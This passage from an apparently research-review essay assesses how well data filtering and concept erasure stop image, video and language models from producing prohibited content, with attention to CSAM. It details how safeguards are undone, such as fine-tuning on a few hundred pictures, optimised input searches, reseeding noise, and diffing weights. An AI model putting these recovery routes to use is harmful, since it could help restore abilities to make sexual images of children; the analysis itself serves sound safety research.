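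The filter had a stronger effect on how old the children looked. Raters put the average age at about 7 and a half in pictures from the unfiltered models and about 15 in pictures from the filtered ones, presumably because the filtered models were adapting what they had learned about adults. In some cases the filtered models were also more likely to produce pictures that looked like paintings or dolls. An adversary who wants a photorealistic picture of a young child would therefore need more than 12 tries, but the published figures don't show how many. A simple count of successes misses this benefit, although a 15-year-old is also legally a child.

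### Adding the concept back

To test what someone with the weights could do, Creţu and colleagues fine-tuned each filtered model on 1,000 examples of the missing concept. The model trained on the smaller collection then needed one more try than its unfiltered counterpart, and the model trained on the larger collection needed no extra tries. The age difference shrank to about three years. The filter was practically no longer an obstacle, though raters remained slightly less confident about what they were seeing.

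The filter had no detectable effect on personalisation. The researchers taught filtered and unfiltered models the likeness of three real children, using eight pictures of each. They found no significant difference in how often the generated pictures showed a child with glasses or in how recognisable the child was. With only ten generated pictures per child and model, and five raters from the research team, the test could have missed a modest difference. The result is still to be expected, because personalisation supplies what the filter removed.

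To rule out an imperfect filter as the explanation, the researchers tested a character that could not have been in the training set. Sprigatito, a Pokémon character, appeared in November 2022, after the training of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They prompted the model with the name and 20 detailed descriptions, making five attempts with each, and as expected never got the character.

After fine-tuning on 200 pictures, the model drew Sprigatito wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts. The training pictures did not need to show Sprigatito with glasses. The name contains the Spanish word for "kitten", which might have given the model a hint, so the researchers repeated the test with the letters scrambled. This time they had to fine-tune more of the model, and it succeeded in 85 of 100 attempts.

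The test covered only one character, and one of the authors did the counting. Sprigatito is also an easy case because it looks like a cat, and the model's training data included plenty of cats. A model trained without any pictures of people might need many more than 200 to learn to draw one. But a filter that removes only children leaves many pictures of adults, who resemble children at least as closely as cats resemble Sprigatito. So the test seems a fair warning about the filters that developers would actually consider, even though filtering has held up better in language models. A filter that can be undone with 200 pictures and a short training run clearly fails the strict standard of incapability.

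### What filtering costs

A sensitive detector removes many harmless pictures. In a test sample made up entirely of pictures of people, the detector that found 94 percent of children also flagged 35 percent of the pictures without children. When Creţu and colleagues applied the filter, it removed 27 percent of each collection. Based on their estimates of how many children the collections contained, roughly three in four of the pictures removed from the smaller collection, and three in five of those removed from the larger, showed no child.

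Labelling is expensive too. Running the most accurate method on the larger collection would have cost about $23,400 and taken 11,920 days if done one picture at a time, so the researchers used a cheaper one. Even that took nine days on eight data-centre graphics processors. For a collection of two billion pictures, they estimate between 10 and 476 years of sequential work, depending on the method. A large company can run much of this in parallel, so time alone wouldn't stop it. A university or a small developer would find it harder to afford.

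Filtering out pictures of children also changed how the models drew other things. Asked for a "mother", the filtered models drew women who looked older, and Koltermann notes that the babies who often appeared with them were gone. Models trained on the larger collection were worse at drawing playgrounds, and their women looked more like paintings. The researchers then tried a detector that removed fewer pictures by mistake. It fixed two of these problems on the larger collection but created new ones on the smaller, including worse drawings of playgrounds.

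Friedrich and colleagues found no such drawbacks. FID, the standard measure of image quality, compares a large batch of generated pictures with real ones, and a lower score is better. Their fully filtered model scored 28.1 and the unfiltered one 27.9, a negligible difference. Scores for how well the pictures matched their captions and how much people would like them were also about the same.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies removed different amounts of data and measured quality differently. Friedrich and colleagues removed 1.2 percent of their pictures, while Creţu and colleagues removed more than a quarter. Creţu and colleagues' own overall quality score mostly showed no significant change either. They found the distortions only when they asked for particular things that tend to appear alongside children. Friedrich and colleagues' scores average over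 thousands of varied captions, so they could easily miss such a change.

A third experiment removed even more data. Sundara Rajan and colleagues started with about 12 million pictures and filtered out 11 categories, including children, weapons, famous characters and, as harmless test cases, dogs and denim. This removed 38 percent of the pictures.

| Study | Pictures removed | Effect on prompting | Effect on other pictures |
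|---|---|---|---|
| Friedrich and colleagues | 1.2% | Unsafe outputs fell from 20.6% to 16.6% | No measurable loss of overall quality |
| Creţu and colleagues | About 27% | Up to 10 more tries for the proxy | Older mothers, fewer playgrounds, more painted-looking women |
| Sundara Rajan and colleagues | About 38% | Requested concepts appeared 0.11% of the time, down from 29.06% | Score for following detailed prompts fell from 84.21 to 79.30 |

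By the security-game formula, the drop in the last row raises the number of tries an adversary needs from 9 to about 2,700, a much stronger result than the other two. Part of the difference comes from how the researchers counted successes. A picture counted only if their automatic judge rated it as certainly showing the exact thing requested, such as a katana or the *Mona Lisa*, whereas Creţu and colleagues accepted a rater's slight confidence. The figure is also an average over all 11 categories, so the rate for children alone may be higher or lower. Still, the result suggests that a broad filter with a good detector can make a model resist prompting fairly well, though with a visible loss of quality. That loss might be acceptable for a hosted model. The tests didn't include fine-tuning.

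Sundara Rajan and colleagues were in fact using the filtered model as a baseline for a way of avoiding that price. Their own design trains on everything but tries to keep the restricted knowledge in a part of the network that can be removed:

1. For each restricted picture, a language model splits the caption in two. One half names the restricted thing ("object 1 is a handgun"), and the other describes the rest of the scene and calls the thing only "object 1".
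2. A detachable set of attention weights receives the first half. The rest of the network receives the second.
3. After training, the developer throws the detachable weights away.

The main network is meant to learn about light, shadow and arrangement from the restricted pictures without learning to draw the restricted content. In a toy version with handwritten digits, thick strokes appeared in the training data only on the restricted digits, 5 to 9. The model still learned to draw thick versions of 0 to 4, and it stopped drawing 5 to 9 once the detachable part was removed.

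On the large collection, this recovered more than half of the lost quality, with a score of 82.31. When prompts requested restricted concepts, they appeared in 1.63 percent of the pictures, which corresponds to about 180 tries. That is much better than no filter but much worse than the plain filter. Developers couldn't lawfully train on CSAM this way, but they could put pictures of children, or adult sexual imagery, into the detachable part, which they would then have to keep secret. In an earlier experiment with a smaller dataset, reattaching that part immediately restored the restricted concepts. The main network has also still trained on the restricted pictures, so it would be surprising if it were harder to retrain than a model that had never trained on them.

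### Video models

All these experiments used image generators, so any conclusions about open video models are inferences. Composition is probably at least as much of a problem for video. Video models such as Wan also learn from still images, so a filter has to cover those too, or the model could still learn a concept that was removed from the clips.

Children are also harder to detect in a video clip, where a child may be visible for only a few frames. The detector that Creţu and colleagues used took about 0.17 seconds per picture. At that speed, checking every frame of an 81-frame clip would take around 14 seconds, and checking a million such clips on one graphics processor would take more than five months. Checking only a sample of frames is faster but will miss more children.

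When a user gives a video generator a photograph to animate, the photograph supplies the person's appearance, including their apparent age. Removing children from the training data is meant to withhold that information. The model supplies only the movement and whatever the photograph doesn't show. Filtering out sexual footage could still limit what the model can add, but fine-tuning could presumably restore that ability, as it did for still images.

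## Why does filtering protect language models better than image models?

The strongest evidence that filtering can work comes from text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removed writing related to biological weapons from a training set, and the resulting language models resisted learning the subject through far more retraining than earlier safeguards had withstood. An image model, by contrast, learned a character that was absent from its original training data from 200 pictures. Whether the language result supports filtering image models depends on why the two differ.

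### The *Deep Ignorance* experiment

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models differed in how the researchers had filtered the text. The full filter had two stages:

1. A program searched every document for 6,178 technical terms drawn from papers on dangerous biology. Documents with fewer than two of the terms stayed in, which cleared about 92 percent of the main training set.
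2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and discarded those that scored above a threshold.

This added 0.83 percent to the computation needed for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and discarded everything the word search had caught.

The researchers tested the models' knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions on related but harmless biology. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent, so they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining questions, the unfiltered model scored 43.0 percent and the strictly filtered one 35.4, where guessing would score 25. In a harder version that never showed the options side by side, the scores were 36.3 and 24.4 percent, so the filtered model did no better than chance. On four general tests, the strictly filtered model averaged 55.5 percent and the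 unfiltered one 56.1, while models filtered in two stages did slightly better than the unfiltered one.

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on 24,453 papers about the removed subject, for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps, but they report that the filtered models resisted throughout. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles didn't bring the knowledge back either.

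This is still far from strict incapability. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such attack takes about ten hours on one graphics processor and costs $50. Training the model took about 15,600 processor-hours, more than a thousand times as much. Maiwald and colleagues also treat the 305 million tokens as roughly the amount needed to recover the lost performance, whereas O'Brien and colleagues report it as the amount their models withstood. Either way, O'Brien and colleagues concede that it "is not a very large amount", because anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They add that their models were weaker than other open models of similar size, and that a better attack might have succeeded sooner.

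### Later tests

Experiments since then agree that filtering weakens the removed ability, but they give a much less encouraging picture of how long the weakness lasts.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. When they filtered out whole documents, the largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation. When they filtered out individual tokens, it matched an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computation. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in models of up to 5 billion parameters, with little loss in the abilities they wanted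 to keep. The gap can widen even if larger filtered models don't know less. In Maiwald and colleagues' protein models, it widened because the unfiltered models improved faster with size.

Filtered models relearned faster in two other studies than *Deep Ignorance* would suggest. Rathi and Radford needed only 1.5 times as much text to restore a document-filtered model as to restore one whose medical knowledge they had suppressed after training, whereas *Deep Ignorance* had reported an advantage of more than ten times. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) needed just 100,000 tokens of medical papers to make a filtered model with a billion parameters predict such papers as well as an unfiltered one. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 3,000 times as much text.

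These results may be compatible, because the later teams measured relearning by how well a model predicts text, while O'Brien and colleagues measured it by correct answers. A model can presumably pick up the vocabulary and style of medical papers well before it can answer an exam question. Medicine also overlaps heavily with the general biology that stayed in the training data. But none of the later language experiments repeated the original attack on a larger model, so the 305 million figure still comes from one set of models and one subject.

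### Knowledge and tendencies

Other teams had already found that language models trained without toxic text, and then trained to behave safely, were sometimes easier to prompt into producing toxic text than unfiltered models. O'Brien and colleagues tested some of these filtered models and found no consistent gain in resistance to fine-tuning.

O'Brien and colleagues speculate that the difference depends on whether filtering targets knowledge or tendencies. In their view, scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents, so a model that has never read those documents can't easily make up what it's missing. Being abusive or going along with a harmful request requires no special knowledge, and a model can learn to do either from many kinds of text.

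Rathi and Radford offer some support for it. They trained models to refuse medical questions, and the model with medical tokens removed from its training data refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. They argue that the filtered model only has to recognise that material is unfamiliar. Toxic remarks lack this signal because they consist of familiar words. Consistent with this explanation, the filtered models could distinguish medical from non-medical text but had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. However, the experiment tested refusal and provides little evidence about how fast a model relearns.

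Prohibited pictures probably fall somewhere in between, though neither team discusses where they belong. Friedrich and colleagues found that models trained on a smaller share of unsafe images produced fewer unsafe pictures, which suggests that there is some visual knowledge to remove. But this knowledge is much less exact than a laboratory fact. Many different pictures would satisfy the same request, whereas an exam question has one right answer. A person can also see at once whether a picture is what they wanted and try again if it isn't, but someone who asks for a scientific fact they don't know can't check the answer so easily.

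O'Brien and colleagues measured the share of questions a language model answered correctly, while Creţu and colleagues counted the tries an image model needed for one success. By the second measure, random guessing on a four-option question would almost always succeed within 11 tries. Some of the contrast between text and images may therefore come from the scoring.

### What the model has to relearn, and from what

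Text is easier to filter than pictures, but this can't be the main reason filtering protects language models better. The word search in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98 percent of the relevant documents in a test set, though with many false alarms, while the best detector of children in pictures caught 94 percent. But fine-tuning overcame the image model's protection even in the test that simulated a perfect filter.

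A more promising explanation is the amount that the model has to relearn.

| Filtered model | What was missing | What relearning took |
|---|---|---|
| Language, 6.9 billion parameters (O'Brien and colleagues) | Dangerous biology | Still resistant after 305 million tokens, by the researchers' account |
| Language, 1 billion parameters (Glarou and Jaggi) | Medicine | 100,000 tokens, judged by text prediction |
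| Proteins, 3 billion parameters (Maiwald and colleagues) | Viral proteins | Less than $80 of computing |
| Images (Creţu and colleagues) | Children | 1,000 pictures |
| Images (Creţu and colleagues) | One cartoon character | 200 pictures |

The top and bottom rows compare a scientific field with a single character, so a large difference is expected. Maiwald and colleagues found evidence that, within one kind of model, the amount a model has to relearn matters. Their larger protein models learned faster per step, but filtering had put them further behind, so they needed more retraining to catch up. Extending this result to the difference between text and image models is an inference. A fair test would teach a filtered language model and a filtered image model equally small things, and none of these experiments did that.

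O'Brien and colleagues put more weight on the scarcity of material for relearning. They say the collection that supplied their 24,453 papers cost over $200,000, though that sum also paid for the test questions and for material on other subjects. They guess an attacker would need "potentially tens of thousands of dollars", plus expert help. They didn't test whether scarcity would stop anyone.

Maiwald and colleagues studied the filtering of protein sequences, which are mostly public. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost capability in even the largest model for less than $80. They estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 for someone who already had a suitable dataset. Some of them work at AISI, as do several of the *Deep Ignorance* team. If computing costs this little, any lasting protection would have to come from the data being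 hard to obtain.

The choice of retraining data also seems to matter a great deal. *Bergson* (2026), a paper on software for tracing what a model learned from which text, describes retraining one of the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models on 130 million tokens. Leaving out the most influential tenth of the tokens set relearning back 21 times as much as leaving out a random tenth. This favours the defender if the influential tenth is hard to find.

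Scarcity protects image models much less, because the pictures needed to undo filtering are easier to obtain. A set of 1,000 pictures of children was enough to undo Creţu and colleagues' filter, and personalisation needs only a few ordinary photographs. CSAM itself is illegal to possess, but a model that can combine concepts it learned separately can generate it without having been trained on it.

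Composition is the explanation with the most direct evidence, at least for image models. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test outside images in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*. They took an open genome model whose developers had left a broad class of viruses out of its training data, fine-tuned it on some of those viruses, and tested it on others they had held back. When the held-back species had close relatives in the new data, the model could predict its sequences about as well as familiar harmless ones after less than an hour of fine-tuning on one processor. When the researchers held back a whole genus, the next larger grouping, the model learned much less. In one case, 2,000 steps of fine-tuning produced no significant improvement.

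A filter's protection therefore seems to last longer when nothing similar to the removed material remains in the training data. This is hard to achieve with images, because a model trained without images of children has still been trained on images of millions of adults.

Fine-tuning on harmless material shows a similar pattern. It did not improve the filtered language models' knowledge of dangerous biology. In the protein models, training on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins closed 63 percent of the gap on one set of viral tests and 33 percent on another. Friedrich and colleagues' filtered image model produced more unsafe pictures after fine-tuning on safe ones. The three studies measured different things, so this ordering is only suggestive, but it is consistent with image models being able to assemble more from the data that remains after filtering.

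### When the user supplies the missing part

Even in language models, filtering fails when the prompt contains the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of papers on the removed subject. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Safeguards added after training helped, but no defense the researchers tried withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied abstract.

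O'Brien and colleagues point out that this may matter less than it seems. If dangerous information is easy to look up, a person can read it without the model's help.

That reassurance doesn't apply to pictures. When someone gives an editing or image-to-video model a photograph of a real person, the photograph, like the abstract, supplies what the model never learned. But an ordinary photograph is harmless by itself. The harm comes when the model turns it into a sexual image, which the user may have no other easy way to make.

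Filtering the training data can't remove a likeness that the user supplies with the request, so the developer can only filter out sexual imagery and hope that the model then can't generate the body. This follows from how such models work, but it would take experiments on editing and video models to show how much protection this filtering gives in practice. The nearest evidence is Creţu and colleagues' personalisation test, in which filtering made no significant difference.

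O'Brien and colleagues see a possible advantage in the same weakness for hosted language models. A provider could train a model without dangerous knowledge, keep that knowledge in a separate database, and give the model access to it only when serving trusted users. The host of an image editor can't withhold photographs in this way because users already have them, so it has to rely on inspecting each upload and each result.

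## Do concept erasure and unlearning remove a concept or only hide it?

Filtering has to happen before training, so it cannot help with a model that already exists. Researchers have instead developed methods for removing a concept from a trained model's weights. They often use the terms *concept erasure* and *unlearning* interchangeably for this, but the terms refer to different aims, and a model can meet one without meeting the other.

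### Two different aims

Research on unlearning began with data deletion. European privacy law gives people a right to have companies delete their personal data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) recounts how researchers wondered whether a developer could also delete the data's influence on a trained model without retraining it. If a model was trained on a dataset *D* and the developer wants it to forget a part *F*, the unlearned model should behave like one trained on *D* without *F*. Retraining from scratch without *F* achieves this by construction, and researchers often call it the "gold standard".

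Some alternatives to full retraining take less computation, but they don't suit large generators. One kind organises the original training so that the developer has to redo only part of it later, which doesn't help with a model already trained in the ordinary way. Another adjusts the finished weights and comes with a proof, under certain assumptions, that the result is close to a retrained model. Bogen and colleagues note that researchers designed nearly all of these methods for simpler models, such as classifiers, and that they take a great deal of computation at the scale of generative AI.

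Concept erasure aims to change a model's outputs. *CleanVideo* (2026), a paper on video models, states this aim as two conditions. When a prompt contains the target concept, the edited model should predict what the original would have predicted for a harmless substitute. For every other prompt, it should predict what the original did. Neither condition involves training data, so the approach suits a concept like nudity, which a model may have learned from a large and unknown part of its training set, as Gandikota and colleagues point out.

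By these definitions, most papers on "unlearning" in image and video generators are about erasure. Bogen and colleagues call erasure "output suppression" and think it is closer to training a model to behave well than to making it forget.

Suppose a developer discovers CSAM in a training set. Erasure may stop the model from producing similar pictures, but the illegal pictures have still shaped its weights, so erasure wouldn't satisfy a law that required their removal. Unlearning would satisfy such a law, but wouldn't guarantee anything about the model's outputs. Bogen and colleagues illustrate this with CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on pictures with permissive licences. Its training set contained no unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it included people's own photographs from places such as Disney World, and the model can draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse.

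It is also hard to say what the developer should remove. If the developer deletes every copyrighted picture of Spiderman, pictures of people in Spiderman costumes remain. Deleting everything that could contribute to an image of Spiderman, including comic books, spiders, red and blue, and the human form, would ruin the model.

Unlearning can at best reproduce a model trained on filtered data, and Creţu and colleagues' filtered models produced the proxy concept within 12 tries. Erasure doesn't have this limit, because it targets the concept itself, including combinations that no training picture showed. But an erased model may stop producing the pictures and still keep the knowledge needed to make them.

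### Steering away from a concept

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), Gandikota and colleagues' 2023 method of training a model towards negatively guided predictions, starts from a statement about probabilities. The edited model should produce a picture *x* with a probability proportional to

P(*x*) / P(*c* | *x*)^η

where P(*x*) is the original model's probability of producing the picture, P(*c* | *x*) is the probability that the picture shows the unwanted concept *c*, and η sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose the original model is equally likely to produce two pictures, one of which shows a church with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.01. With η at 1, the division makes the second picture 90 times as likely as the first.

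A diffusion model predicts noise and has no list of probabilities to edit. But Bayes' rule turns the statement into a target for the noise prediction:

target = unconditional prediction − η × (conditional prediction − unconditional prediction)

Both predictions on the right come from a frozen copy of the original model. The developer supplies only the concept's name, and the model being edited generates the half-finished pictures it trains on. The original experiments used 1,000 training steps, with one picture per step.

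To see what happens to a prompt afterwards, take a single number in the latent. Say that the original model's unconditional prediction for it is 0.20 and its prediction for "church" is 0.30. With a guidance weight of 7, the original model's guided prediction is

0.20 + 7 × (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.90

With η at 1, ESD trains the conditional prediction towards 0.20 − (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.10. If the unconditional prediction hasn't changed, the guided prediction becomes

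0.20 + 7 × (0.10 − 0.20) = −0.50

The word "church" now moves this number 0.70 below the unconditional prediction, instead of 0.70 above it as before. The same reversal happens across the latent at every step, so the picture moves away from churches and becomes something else the model is likely to generate.

The arithmetic also suggests why this kind of erasure could be shallow. The training target reverses the sign of what the original model learned about churches. A network could match that target by still computing what a church looks like and then reversing the result, and nothing in the training objective penalises it for keeping that information.

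Gandikota and colleagues tried two versions of ESD. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention weights, through which the prompt enters the network. It works best for something like a named artist's style, because it has little effect unless the prompt includes the name. ESD-u changes the other weights, which help draw a concept whether or not the prompt mentions it. They recommended ESD-u for nudity, since prompts that never mention nudity can also produce it.

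### Rewriting the tables that read the prompt

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) needs no step-by-step training. Each cross-attention layer contains tables of weights that convert the encoded prompt into a form the rest of the network can use. UCE calculates new tables directly. Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearn in Context*, write the goal of this family of methods as choosing a new table *W*′ that minimises

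Σ ‖*W*′*e* − *W**a*‖² + Σ ‖*W*′*p* − *W**p*‖²

Here *W* is the old table, *e* is the encoding of a concept to erase, *a* is the encoding of a harmless anchor to replace it, and *p* is the encoding of a concept to keep. The first sum makes the new table give the same output for "church" as the old one gave for the anchor. The second keeps the outputs for everything on the preservation list unchanged. This is an ordinary least-squares problem, so a formula solves it.

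Real encodings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the difficulty. Suppose the old table passes encodings on unchanged, and "church" is (1, 0), "meadow" is (0, 1) and the anchor is (0, 0). The new table has to turn (1, 0) into (0, 0) and leave (0, 1) unchanged, so it replaces the first number with zero and keeps the second. If someone then asks for a cathedral, encoded as (0.8, 0.6), the new table turns this into (0, 0.6). It has removed only part of the encoding, which is a failure whether the developer wanted to keep cathedrals or erase them.

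The edit also changes only how the network processes words, so the weights it uses to draw a spire are unchanged.

### Pushing the concept out of the weights

Gradient ascent targets the model's ability to draw the concept more directly. It reverses ordinary training on pictures of the concept, adjusting the weights to make the model's noise prediction worse. It has to stop early because continuing soon makes the model worse at drawing everything. Lu and colleagues used 500 pictures per concept and usually trained for 60 steps.

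In the task-vector method, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model to be *better* at generating the concept, then moves each original weight in the opposite direction to its change in the copy. With the edit strength of 1.75 used in Lu and colleagues' experiments, a weight that fine-tuning raises from 0.500 to 0.520 would be edited to 0.500 − 1.75 × 0.020 = 0.465.

To anticipate attacks, developers of adversarially trained erasure erase a concept, search for inputs that still produce it, erase those too, and repeat. Grebe, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *GEM*, count both RECE and the later STEREO in this group. According to *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026), RECE alternates between making a closed-form edit like UCE's and calculating an encoding that counteracts it. STEREO combines its adversarial search with fine-tuning meant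 to preserve the model's usefulness.

Erasing CSAM raises a legal problem that doesn't arise in experiments on churches and dogs. ESD has the model partly generate the concept during training, and gradient ascent and task vectors need finished pictures of it. In a country where generating CSAM is illegal for any purpose, a developer could hardly use these methods on it directly. A closed-form edit like UCE's avoids this problem because it needs only encodings of words. With the other methods, the developer would have to erase a lawful ingredient instead, such as nudity.

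### Testing whether the knowledge is still there

Lu and colleagues tried to distinguish two ways an edited model might stop producing a concept. In *avoidance*, the prompt no longer guides the model to the concept, but the model could still generate it if guided there another way. In *removal*, the prompt still guides the model towards the concept, but pictures of it are no longer likely outputs, so the model produces something similar instead. Rohit Gandikota and David Bau, who helped create ESD, co-authored the study, whose results were unfavourable to that method.

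The researchers applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, trying to remove ten objects and three artists' styles, one at a time. They then tested the edited models with several probes and used a classifier to check whether the concept appeared. Two probes, which require access to the weights, searched for inputs that would bring the concept back. Another had the edited model finish a picture that the original model had barely started. The last column shows how often the edited models correctly drew things that weren't targeted for erasure.

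| Method | Concept named in the prompt | First optimised search | Second optimised search | Finishing the original's picture | Unrelated things drawn correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 42.7% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 37.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 36.5% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 32.5% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 2.4% | 60.4% |
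| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 1.1% | 52.2% |

Judged by the first column alone, every method works. An ordinary user of the ESD-x model would need about 82 tries for a 95 percent chance of the erased concept, by the formula from the security game. At 65.9 percent, someone with an optimised input would need three. (These are averages over all the concepts, so the numbers for any one of them could be quite different.)

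The search works from pictures of the concept, so it may supply some of the missing information itself. But the same search recovered almost nothing from models unlearned with gradient ascent, and the other probes rank the methods in a broadly similar order. The simplest explanation for the UCE and ESD-x results is that those models retain most of their knowledge of the concept.

How robust RECE appears depends heavily on the test. The first search brings the concept back in more than half of the pictures, while the second does so in only 7.2 percent, close to the 6.5 percent for gradient ascent. A developer who ran only the second search would greatly overestimate RECE's robustness.

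The probe that uses a half-finished picture is useful for diagnosis but isn't much of a threat, because anyone who can run the original model to start the picture could also use it to finish the picture. The probe also becomes harder to interpret as the starting picture gets more complete, because more of the concept is already in it. With a slightly later starting point, STEREO's rate rose from 3.2 to 21.2 percent, while gradient ascent's rose only from 1.1 to 3.2 percent.

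In another test, the edited models filled in a hole in a picture of the concept. The classifier recognised the concept in 62 to 69 percent of the results, compared with 78 percent for the unedited model, but these rates are weak evidence because it was applied to the whole picture, most of which was original. A similarity score for the hole alone is more informative, and it was 29.5 for the unedited model, 26.9 for UCE and 22.7 for STEREO. The task-vector model, which had resisted both searches well, still filled in recognisable parts of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*.

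Finally, the researchers added extra randomness during generation and kept the best of many attempts. The concept returned in 30.7 percent of cases for ESD-x, 2.7 percent for gradient ascent and 1.1 percent for STEREO. The last two rates are low, but this crude method sometimes recovered an erased church when both optimised searches had failed, so even the methods closest to removal had left some of the concept in the model.

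Lu and colleagues also looked at what the models drew instead of the concept as erasure strength increased. Gradient ascent and task vectors tended to settle on one consistent replacement, as we would expect if the concept had been removed. The two ESD versions produced a varied mixture, much like the original model's output without a prompt. The researchers don't claim that every method fits only one category. STEREO and task vectors look like removal under some probes and avoidance under others.

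The study covered one model from 2022 and 13 harmless concepts. I expect nudity to be harder to remove than a golf ball because it is a broader concept and appears in many more contexts, but these experiments can't confirm that.

### What thoroughness costs

The methods rank in almost exactly the reverse order in the last column of the table compared with the others. The original model drew the requested thing correctly 78 percent of the time when finishing its own pictures. For unrelated concepts, UCE hardly lowers that rate, while gradient ascent and STEREO reduce it to little more than half.

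General damage to the model may partly explain why gradient ascent resists the probes, but it can't be the whole explanation. If it were, the erased concept would suffer about as much as everything else. Instead, the model drew unrelated things correctly 52.2 percent of the time and the erased concept only 0.6 percent of the time. The edit suppresses the target concept but also damages the model's ability to draw a good deal else.

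For prohibited content, some of that damage may be acceptable. A developer who wants a model that can't draw nudity may not mind if it also gets worse at swimwear. But few people would use a general-purpose image model that fails at nearly half of ordinary requests, so a developer under commercial pressure will tend to choose a method from the top of the table.

Later work has made the trade-off less severe. Pham and colleagues blame part of it on training with isolated keywords. When a model draws "Barack Obama", it may also draw a suit and an American flag, so training it to replace the entire picture with something neutral also teaches it to avoid suits and flags. They instead train on matched pairs, such as a celebrity waving and an anonymous person waving. Because the waving is the same in both, only the identity has to change.

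They tested this by erasing five objects at once. With plain ESD, a classifier failed to recognise the erased objects in 89.1 percent of pictures (the erasure rate), but it recognised the objects that should have survived in only 47.0 percent. Training on more varied prompts without the pairing raised the erasure rate to 98.7 percent but lowered recognition of the other objects to 35.0 percent. With the pairing, the erasure rate was 95.4 percent and recognition of the other objects was 73.0 percent. The pairing also helped an adversarially trained method, raising recognition of the other objects from 45.9 to 73.2 percent while the erasure rate fell from 100 to 98.8 percent.

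So at least some of the damage came from imprecise training and was avoidable. The pairing also made recovery harder. In one attack on another erasure method, a score measuring the concept's recovery fell from 39.6 to 14.9 with the pairing, though the concept still came back to some extent.

### Concepts that return by chance

An erased concept can also return without any attack. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) generated 4,000 pictures with models edited by standard methods and found the erased concept in nearly 1,000. They found that only some random starting points still lead to the concept.

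Safety benchmarks often test each prompt with a single fixed starting noise, so they can miss concepts that return when the noise changes. Koma and colleagues took prompts that had passed such a test and changed only the starting noise. The concept returned in up to 55 percent of generations, depending on the method. At the highest rate, a user would very likely get the concept within about four tries.

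They attribute this to the small number of training steps that erasure can run before it damages the rest of the model. If only some starting points lead to the concept, most randomly chosen training examples do not train the model to avoid it. They therefore used a classifier to find the examples in which the concept still appeared and gave those more weight. For nudity, this reduced how often the concept returned by an average of 67.2 percent across four methods. With that reduction, a method that failed 55 percent of the time would still fail about 18 percent of the time, and a user would need 16 tries instead of four.

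### What an edit gives away

Erasure can also reveal what the developer wanted to hide. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that someone with both the edited weights and the public original can identify the erased concepts and estimate their number within seconds, without generating a picture. The paper reports that this works for image and video models and for a range of erasure methods.

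This doesn't prove that the concept is still in the edited model, since the information comes from comparing two sets of weights. It also doesn't work if the developer never released the original. But it is a serious drawback if a developer offers to erase the likeness of anyone who asks, such as people already targeted with sexual images. Deng and colleagues point out that someone could then learn from the edited weights who had asked for protection.

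### Newer image models

Most of these methods date from when diffusion models were built on U-Nets, and some depend on that design. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) explains that FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 have no separate cross-attention layers for a method like UCE to edit, and that they use more than one text encoder. The paper instead edits one of the text encoders and uses it in FLUX. This cut nudity generation by nearly half without changing how well ordinary pictures matched their prompts. But anyone can put the original encoder back into an open-weight model, so the edit works more like a removable filter than a change in what the model can draw.

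Grebe and colleagues designed GEM for these newer models. It uses two signals from a frozen copy of the original model to steer the edited model towards a harmless alternative and away from the unwanted concept. Compared with EraseFlow, the leading earlier method, GEM lowered the rate of unsafe pictures by a further 17 percentage points for nudity and nearly 15 for gore, and was more than four times as fast. In a test of erasing celebrities, the share of other celebrities that the model could still draw rose from 16.7 to 74.7 percent in the best case. This again suggests that much of the unintended damage in earlier work was avoidable.

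These results cover only what the models produce when prompted. They show that erasure can work about as well on current architectures as it did on older ones, but determining whether a model has lost a concept or merely avoids it requires the kind of probing that Lu and colleagues did on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

### Video models

Erasure methods made for images transfer poorly to video. *FADE* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) applied four of them to the smaller Wan2.1 model to erase ten kinds of object. Before erasure, a classifier recognised the requested object in 77.8 percent of frames, averaged over the nine kinds that the model could draw. UCE reduced this only to 71.6 percent, ESD-u to 63.5 and the best of the four to 54.0.

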